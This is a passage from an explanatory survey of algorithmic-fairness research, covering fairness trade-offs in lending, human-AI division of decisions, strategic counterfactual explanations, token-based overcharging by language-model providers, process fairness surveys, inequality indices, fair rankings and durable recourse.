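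Valera's recent work moves further from the constraints she designed with Zafar. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026), written by her Saarland group with researchers in Zurich, argues that fixing a fairness constraint before examining the available trade-offs can mislead. It proposes first calculating how each possible policy would affect everyone involved, then letting the parties choose.

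The calculation involves the lender's profit, the benefit or harm to applicants, and a "social planner's" score for how the benefits are distributed across groups. The planner could be a regulator. The effect on applicants can differ from the effect on the lender. For example, a wrongful refusal does more harm to someone with nowhere else to borrow. An egalitarian planner adds up the gaps between groups, while one who follows the philosopher John Rawls looks only at how well the worst-off group does.

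On the German credit data, a lender using a separate cut-off for each group could do well by the Rawlsian standard and keep about 98% of its maximum profit, but closing the egalitarian gap completely left it with less than 75%. Policies chosen for accuracy and equal true positive rates often did worse on profit and benefit than policies chosen directly for profit and benefit. Gupta and colleagues do not reject the older measures, which their framework reproduces under certain assumptions about who gains what.

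Randomness is used here for a different reason, to equalize the groups' expected benefits. Suppose one rule benefits group A by 10 units more than group B, and another does the reverse. A lender that picks between the two rules with equal probability for each applicant gives both groups the same expected benefit and earns the average of the two profits. There may be no single cut-off that does as well. On the German data, partly random policies beat fixed ones under the egalitarian standard. An applicant who loses the draw to someone with an identical file may still object, since the groups' benefits are equal only on average. The framework also needs figures for how much a loan or a refusal is worth to people, and these will be harder to agree on than error rates.

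### De: which cases should go to people?

De worked on dividing decisions between a model and human experts, whereas the work above assumes that the algorithm makes every decision. Most models are trained as if they will handle every case, even when people will take over the hard ones. *Regression Under Human Assistance* (De, Okati and colleagues, 2019; published at AAAI in 2020) instead trains the model only for the cases it will handle.

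Their model predicts a number, such as the severity of an eye disease, from a weighted sum of features. Let *S* be the set of cases that go to people, at most *n* of them, *c*<sub>i</sub> the human error on case *i*, *y*<sub>j</sub> the true value for case *j*, and *w* the model's weights. The method chooses *S* and *w* together to minimise

Σ<sub>i in S</sub> *c*<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j not in S</sub> [(*y*<sub>j</sub> − *w*·*x*<sub>j</sub>)² + λ‖*w*‖²].

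The first sum is the human error, and the second is the model's error plus a penalty that discourages extreme weights. A formula gives the best weights for any given *S*. Choosing *S* is difficult because there are so many possible sets. The team proved the problem NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time.

They use a greedy algorithm that starts with the model handling every case. At each step, it tries moving each remaining case to the humans, retraining the model each time, and keeps the move that reduces the total error most, until *n* cases have moved. Because the answer to a new case isn't known, a second model then learns to recognise which new cases resemble those given to people.

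The greedy choice is guaranteed to achieve at least 1/(1 + 1/(1 − α)) of the best possible value, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how far the problem departs from diminishing returns. This fraction is largest when α is 0, where it equals one half. The theorem applies the fraction to −log of the total error, which is negative under the paper's own conditions, so the inequality makes sense only when applied to the improvement over full automation. The guarantee also requires human errors to be fairly small.

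In tests on eye images and on tweets containing hate-speech terms, the method beat four alternatives at most levels of automation. Its error levelled off once people handled about 30% of cases, and De and colleagues concluded that clinics could halve their experts' workload with similar results. One image the method passed to people had yellow spots that looked like a sign of one disease but came from another. The medical evidence is weaker because no doctors took part. The team simulated their judgements by drawing random scores centred on a single expert's verdict. When the team made the simulated experts unreliable on some images, handing over too many cases increased the error.

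*Classification Under Human Assistance* (2020) extended the idea to support vector machines, which sort cases into categories. It still assumed that the human error was known in advance.

At IIT Bombay, De has largely moved on to graphs, which represent networks of linked items, and to data-efficient learning, which trains models on fewer examples. He continued to publish with Gomez Rodriguez on sharing decisions between people and machines until at least 2022. His work on data-efficient learning is related to that research, because choosing a few useful training examples is much the same mathematical task as choosing which cases to hand over.

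### Tsirtsis: explanations that change the applicants

Valera's recourse method looks for the action that takes the applicant the least effort. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, NeurIPS 2020) considers the same advice from the lender's side. If a bank tells customers that paying off 20% of their card debt will get them a loan, some will do it, and the bank's pool of applicants will change. The bank should therefore consider that response when choosing its explanations, and perhaps its approval rule.

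A hypothetical example shows why the two choices should be made together. A lender has 100 applicants in each of three bands, with repayment rates of 50%, 75% and 90%. Each loan costs the lender 0.7 and each repayment brings in 1. Applicants can move up one band but not two, and those who move up repay at the rate of their new band. The lender is willing to publish one explanation.

| The lender's choice | Low band | Middle band | High band | Profit |
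|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve middle and high, explain nothing | Refused | Approved | Approved | 25 |
| Approve middle and high, explain how to reach the middle | Move up, approved | Approved | Approved | 30 |
| Approve only high, explain how to reach it | Refused | Move up, approved | Approved | 40 |

The lender profits most by refusing the middle band, whom it would otherwise have approved, so that they improve. This follows the rule that Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez derive, under which the lender rejects a creditworthy applicant if one of its explanations describes a safer position she could reach. They defend this by arguing that greater improvement is likely to leave people better off in the long run. But the rejected applicant bears the burden, and in the table the low band gets nothing.

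With many possible feature combinations, finding the best set of explanations is NP-hard, even for a fixed approval rule. The proof shows that a fast method would also solve the set cover problem, which asks whether a limited number of given sets can cover every item on a list. For a fixed rule, each extra explanation adds less profit than the one before, so a greedy algorithm that keeps adding the explanation that raises profit most achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible profit. When the lender also chooses the rule, an extra explanation can reduce profit, and a version that picks at random among the best candidates guarantees 1/*e*, or about 37%.

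On data from the lending platform LendingClub and from a bank's credit cards, both algorithms earned more than giving no explanations or giving the explanations that asked for the least change. In the credit card data, which include overdue payments that nobody can erase, better explanations alone led few people to improve, but changing the rule as well led a large share to improve. Without a quota for each age group, the fixed-rule algorithm gave no explanations suited to people over 60. Adding the quota fixed this.

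These gains come from simulated applicants, who respond exactly as the theory assumes. The LendingClub data also cover only accepted loans, so the repayment estimates have the selective labels problem that Valera's team had described. Most importantly, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez assume that applicants who improve their figures will repay like people who already had those figures, and they accept that this will often be false in practice. The lender loses money if applicants improve their figures without becoming safer borrowers.

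### Narrowing the choice of actions

In a later study from his time as a doctoral student, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested, with real people, a way of combining human and machine judgement. People who receive AI advice usually have to work out when to trust it. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that removes this need. The AI rules out the options it rates as poor, and the person must choose from the rest.

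The 1,600 participants each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles, picking one burning tile to extinguish at each step. The AI scored every burning tile between 0 and 1, and the system offered only those whose scores, after a small random boost, came within a margin ε of the best. Players could choose freely when ε was 1, but almost always had to follow the AI when ε was near 0.

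Players did best with ε around 0.1, performing 29.65% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the AI alone, on a measure based on how many tiles caught fire. The AI was far better than unaided players, so most of the first gain comes from following it closely. The small second gain is more interesting because it means people improved on the AI when choosing among its preferred options. The team appears to have chosen the best ε and measured its benefit on the same games, so the 2.31% may be slightly overstated.

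To find the margin with fewer trials, the researchers proved that average results change smoothly with ε, then designed an algorithm that tests a few values and concentrates on the promising ranges. Straitouri and colleagues concede that a single toy game is limited evidence about real emergencies. The AI in the game also had all the information the players had. A fire officer or doctor may have information that the software lacks, which would make human choice more valuable but also make it more dangerous to remove an option wrongly.

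### Overcharging by the token

People who pay to use a language model also depend on algorithms they cannot inspect. Providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that the same text can be split into tokens in many ways. If a model writes "Damascus" as "Dam" and "ascus", the provider can report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four tokens instead of two. The customer can't detect the overcharge because the word looks the same either way.

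Providers could still overcharge customers even if they had to publish the probabilities with which the model chose each token, which would let customers challenge an implausible split. The team proved that finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, but a provider can overcharge without finding it. Their simple algorithm splits some tokens further, checks whether the result looks plausible and reports the honest version if it doesn't. With a small Llama model, it overcharged by up to 11.2% when the model could choose from a very wide range of tokens, and by 1.8% or 0.28% under tighter limits. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of the checks. The method worked only at settings that make the output unusually varied, such as those for creative writing, and the paper offers no evidence that any provider uses it.

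Artola Velasco and colleagues proposed charging by the character. They proved that when the total price is the sum of the token prices, the incentive to misreport how text is split into tokens disappears only if each token's price is the sum of fixed prices for its characters. A provider that charges €10 per million tokens, with an average of four characters per token, could charge €2.50 per million characters and keep its average margin. It would earn less on text that needs many short tokens. The change would not stop a provider from running a cheaper model than the one advertised, or from padding reasoning that the customer never sees.

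## How did Grgić-Hlača, Speicher and Biega widen the measurement of unfairness?

Disparate impact and disparate mistreatment both compare outcomes between groups. But a defendant may object to a risk score that counts his parents' arrests against him, even if the score treats every group alike. Nina Grgić-Hlača studied which information people think a decision may use. Till Speicher measured inequality between individuals, and Asia Biega studied how ranked lists distribute attention.

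### Process fairness

Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, a workshop paper from 2016, proposed judging a decision by the information it uses. The same four researchers developed the idea in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2018. There, the process fairness of a program is the share of people who think it fair to use every one of its inputs. If *U* is everyone surveyed and *U*<sub>f</sub> the people who accept input *f*, a program with the set of inputs *F* scores

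|∩<sub>f in F</sub> *U*<sub>f</sub>| / |*U*|.

If eight people out of ten accept the use of earlier offences, six accept age, and five accept both, a program that uses both inputs scores 50%. Adding an input can never raise the score, but it lowers it less when the people who object to that input already object to another one in use. This property lets fast algorithms look for an accurate set of inputs within a limit on unfairness without trying every combination. That matters for one of the team's two datasets, records of police stops in New York, whose 30 inputs allow more than a billion combinations. The other dataset, ProPublica's COMPAS data, has nine inputs.

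For each dataset, the team asked 200 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether each input was fair to use. They then asked whether using it would be fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether using it would be fair if it led to more false alarms about one group than another. The team added these two questions because people can judge whether an input is private or relevant but are bad at guessing how it will affect the results. On both datasets, programs with high process fairness also had roughly equal error rates across groups, but they were less accurate.

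Under this definition, a respondent who objects to even one input counts against the whole program, so programs with many inputs tend to score low. If a different 3% of people object to each of 30 inputs, the program scores 10%, even though each input has 97% support. *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning* (Belitz, Jiang and Bosch, 2021) instead treats unfairness as a matter of degree, with an adjustable weight for unfairness relative to accuracy.

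### What people objected to in COMPAS

ProPublica's data contain only a few facts about each defendant, but the COMPAS questionnaire covers much more, including friends, school and free time. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 Americans whether ten kinds of information from the questionnaire were fair to use in bail decisions. The respondents were 196 Mechanical Turk workers and 380 people from a sample chosen to resemble the US population. The table gives the workers' answers for six of the ten; the rest of the answers were neutral.

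| Information | Example of a question | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | Is the charge a felony? | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | How often have you violated parole? | 94% | 3% |
| Personality | Can you sweet-talk people? | 46% | 44% |
| Criminal attitudes | May a hungry person steal? | 40% | 51% |
| Family's and friends' criminal history | How many friends have been arrested? | 26% | 67% |
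| Education and school behaviour | What were your high school grades? | 21% | 71% |

A majority called five of the ten unfair. None of the five is race or gender, so anti-discrimination law does not restrict their use.

The researchers also asked people to rate each kind of information on eight properties. Four concern the information itself: whether it is reliable, relevant, private, and a result of the person's own choices. The other four concern causes and effects: whether it makes someone more likely to break bail, whether using it could create a vicious cycle, whether using it harms a protected group, and whether membership of such a group causes it. Relevance had the largest effect, with each extra point on the seven-point scale multiplying the odds of a "fair" judgment by about 2.5. The two properties closest to discrimination, harm to a protected group and being caused by membership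 of one, had no statistically significant effect.

A single formula for all respondents used a person's eight ratings to predict whether they would call the information fair. It was right 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% for the representative sample. The team counted neutral answers as fair, so always guessing "fair" would have been right for 57% of the workers' answers. Most of the formula's mistakes were about mild opinions.

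Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in much the same way but disagree about the facts, especially about causes. If so, better data could settle some of the disputes. But each person gave both the ratings and the fairness judgment, and someone who dislikes a question about school grades may call it irrelevant for that reason. The team found that asking about fairness barely changed the overall pattern of the ratings, but this doesn't rule out that individuals fitted their ratings to a judgment they had already made.

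The disagreement about causes poses a difficulty for the causal approach to recourse that Valera helped to develop. That approach starts from a diagram of what influences what, and the people in this survey did not come close to agreeing on one.

### Whose opinion counts?

Surveys about fairness can record unjust opinions or ask the wrong people. The Mechanical Turk workers were more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole, and Grgić-Hlača and her co-authors never claimed that they were the right judges. The wider literature also relies on narrow samples. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed 39 studies and found that almost all the data came from Western democracies, with 23 of the studies conducted in the United States.

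In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020) tested how much the choice of respondents matters. The final version, from 2022, uses a survey of 329 Americans about eight inputs to a bail decision. Very conservative respondents rated the inputs about one point fairer on a seven-point scale than very liberal ones did, but people across the political spectrum ranked the inputs in nearly the same order. A more liberal panel would therefore give almost any program a lower score for process fairness, but would probably remove the same inputs first as a more conservative one.

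People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile offences 0.7 to 0.8 points less fair than others did. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues take this as a reason to put people with such experience on oversight boards. The recommendation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only about 48 respondents had been to a hearing, and the researchers tested 80 combinations of personal trait and input, about four of which would look significant by chance.

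Opinions about fairness also depend on what people have just read. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) described to 716 Americans a hiring program that was biased against Black applicants. About half of the participants first read two paragraphs on racial injustice in hiring. White participants who had read them judged the program's outcomes less fair than other white participants did (−1.6 against −1.3, on a scale from −3 to 3). Among participants from other racial groups, those who had read them judged the outcomes less unfair (−1.2 against −1.6). One explanation the team offers is that a reminder of human prejudice makes a machine look more objective, even one that discriminates. All the averages were on the unfair side of the scale. Explaining that such programs learn from past human decisions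 had little or no effect.

The study of affirmative algorithms by Lima and colleagues, with 1,193 participants, shows what can go wrong when a survey averages over such differences. Nearly everyone approved of programs that ignored group membership and condemned those that favoured privileged groups. People disagreed about affirmative programs, which favour historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as neutral programs, while conservatives rated them as badly as discriminatory ones. In bail decisions, opinion split by race, and non-white participants rated affirmative programs as highly as neutral ones. But two thirds of the participants were white, and affirmative programs received about the same average rating as discriminatory ones. A rule based on that average would have overridden the views of the people such programs are meant to help.

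### Inequality between individuals

Most fairness tests give a yes or no, but a lender may have to choose between two programs that both fail. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrowed a measure that economists use for unequal incomes. They replaced income with the benefit *b* that a person gets from a decision:

*b* = prediction − truth + 1.

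For a loan, the prediction is 1 if the lender approves and 0 if it refuses, and the truth is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. A correct decision gives a benefit of 1, an undeserved loan 2 and a wrongful refusal 0. The generalized entropy index of *n* people with average benefit μ is then

1/(*n*α(α − 1)) × Σ [(*b*<sub>i</sub>/μ)<sup>α</sup> − 1],

where α is a parameter that the researchers set to 2 in their experiments. The index is zero when everyone has the same benefit. It also splits exactly into a part between groups, which is what remains if everyone receives their group's average, and a part within groups.

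In an example with four applicants, a lender decides correctly about both people in group A, approving A1 and refusing A2. In group B, it approves B1, who would not repay, and refuses B2, who would. The benefits are 1, 1, 2 and 0, with an average of 1, so the index is (0 + 0 + 3 − 1)/8 = 0.25. The average benefit is 1 in both groups, so all of the unfairness is within groups.

That result depends heavily on what counts as a benefit. The paper lists other definitions of benefit that reflect other ideas of fairness, and two of them give quite different results for the same four decisions.

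| What earns a benefit | A1, A2, B1, B2 | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction − truth + 1 | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A correct decision | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| An approval | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The lender got everything right in group A and everything wrong in group B, which is an extreme case of disparate mistreatment. The first row shows no gap between the groups because an undeserved loan and a wrongful refusal cancel out in the average. Speicher and his co-authors accept that the right values depend on the task and may be hard to determine.

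Their preferred benefit function can also favour very inaccurate programs. Suppose 10% of applicants would repay and the lender can't tell which ones. Refusing everyone is 90% accurate and has an index of 0.056. Approving everyone is 10% accurate but has an index of 0.012. The second index is lower because the index divides by the average benefit, which undeserved loans raise.

The score also depends on group size. In an example from the paper, a 20-point gap in false positive rates scores 0.06 when the larger group has the higher rate and 0.04 when the smaller group does. The measure counts every person equally, so the same gap counts for less when it disadvantages a minority.

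On the COMPAS data, unfairness between groups was a tiny fraction of the total. For one standard program, it did not exceed about 0.01 at any cut-off, while total unfairness reached almost 0.6. The team then applied Zafar's constraint to equalise how often the program wrongly predicted that white and other defendants would reoffend. As the gap between the groups narrowed, unfairness among white defendants grew, and over part of the range total unfairness rose too. Zafar was a co-author and so helped document this side effect of his own method. The small share doesn't make the gap between groups unimportant, because with only a few groups, most differences are bound to be between individuals within the same group, and the share grows as the groups become finer.

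IBM's open-source toolkit AI Fairness 360 includes the index with the same benefit function. *Impacts of Individual Fairness on Group Fairness* (2022) examined how far the index measured on a sample can differ from its true value in the population.

Speicher later studied how language models memorise their training text, which can expose private data. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024), he, Gummadi and others repeatedly trained models on random strings, because a model can't predict a random string from its knowledge of language. Models from three families went through the same phases as they memorised the strings.

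### Attention in rankings

A loan decision concerns one applicant at a time, but sellers on a website compete for places on a list. Searchers look mostly at the top, so a seller can lose most of the attention over a tiny difference in score. In *Equity of Attention* (2018), Biega, Gummadi and Weikum argued that attention should be proportional to relevance, meaning how well a seller suits the search. No single list can achieve this, since two equally relevant sellers can't share first place. The team therefore added up attention and relevance over many searches.

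Suppose two sellers are equally relevant in ten searches, and whoever comes first gets one unit of attention. If the order never changes, one gets 10 units and the other none. If they take turns, each gets 5. The measure of unfairness is

Σ |*A*<sub>i</sub> − *R*<sub>i</sub>|,

where *A*<sub>i</sub> is seller *i*'s total attention and *R*<sub>i</sub> her total relevance, scaled so that the relevance scores in each search add up to 1. Each seller here has earned 5 units, so the fixed order has an unfairness of 5 + 5 = 10 and the alternating order has none.

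Future searches on a real website are unknown, so the method reorders one list at a time. It chooses the order that brings everyone's running totals closest together, which usually means promoting sellers who have had less attention than they earned. To protect the searcher, the new list must also keep at least a share θ of the original list's score. That score is the sum of (2<sup>r</sup> − 1)/log<sub>2</sub>(*j* + 1) over the list's top places, where *r* is the relevance of the seller in place *j*.

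This condition can block fairness altogether. If one seller has a relevance of 0.6 and the other 0.4, swapping them keeps only 62% of the quality of the top place. A website that measures quality by the top place and requires at least 80% will never make the swap, so the second seller gets no attention despite deserving 40% of it.

The team tested the method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as the measure of relevance and simulating attention. With the usual order, unfairness grew steadily with every search. Without a quality limit, the method kept it from growing steadily, and when the top place got all the attention, unfairness fell almost to zero each time the number of searches reached a multiple of the number of listings. Many listings had tied ratings, so the first rounds of reordering did not reduce quality. But Boston had 3,944 listings, so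 a host could wait through thousands of searches for a turn at the top.

The method assumes that the relevance scores are right. If guests give lower ratings to hosts from a minority, it will give those hosts less attention. Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention for everyone when a website suspects bias and can't correct it. That removes the effect of prejudiced ratings, but it also ignores real differences in quality. Later papers have used the original measure, including *Privacy-Preserving Fair Item Ranking* (2023).

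### Less data, and advice that lasts

European privacy law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. It is unclear what this means for a website whose purpose is to personalise recommendations, since more data might always help a little. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (2020), Biega and others tested how well recommendation programs work with less data about each user. The quality of recommendations could fall only slightly on average, but it fell more for some users than for others. A company that checks only the average could therefore comply in a way that harms a minority of its users.

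Biega has since worked on hiring, where applicants also compete for limited places. She co-wrote the survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) with Alessandro Fabris and others. It leaves open whether hiring software is less biased than the recruiters it replaces.

Competition also undermines algorithmic recourse, the advice that tells rejected people how to succeed next time. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025), which Biega and Fabris co-authored, gives an example with two places per round. Four people apply, and the weaker of the two winners scores 0.51, so the two losers are told to reach 0.51. Both do, but in the next round a newcomer scores higher and takes one of the places, so one of the two reapplicants is rejected despite having followed the advice.

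Their solution is to aim higher than the last cut-off, but not too high. One part of the program chooses a target score that should still be good enough several rounds later, and another finds changes that would bring each person to that score. The program learns by trial and error in a simulated job market, where applicants may fail to make the changes, delay their return or give up. Its reward depends on three things:

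- **Reliability** is the share of people who followed the advice, reapplied and got in.
- **Feasibility** is the share of rejected people who manage to follow the advice and reapply.
- **Equality** means setting similar target scores for everyone.

If the advice didn't have to be feasible, the program could make it perfectly reliable by telling everyone to become an ideal candidate. In the simulations, the method balanced feasibility and lasting validity much better than earlier methods.

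Ceccon and colleagues assume that their simulated applicants' characteristics don't affect one another, as real applicants' do, so they leave out the knock-on effects at the centre of Valera's work on recourse. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (2026) addresses the moving cut-off more directly. Its method predicts how applicants will respond to advice, calculates the resulting cut-off, and adjusts both the advice and who receives it. The calculation includes applicants who were accepted at first, because they have to keep competing for their places.
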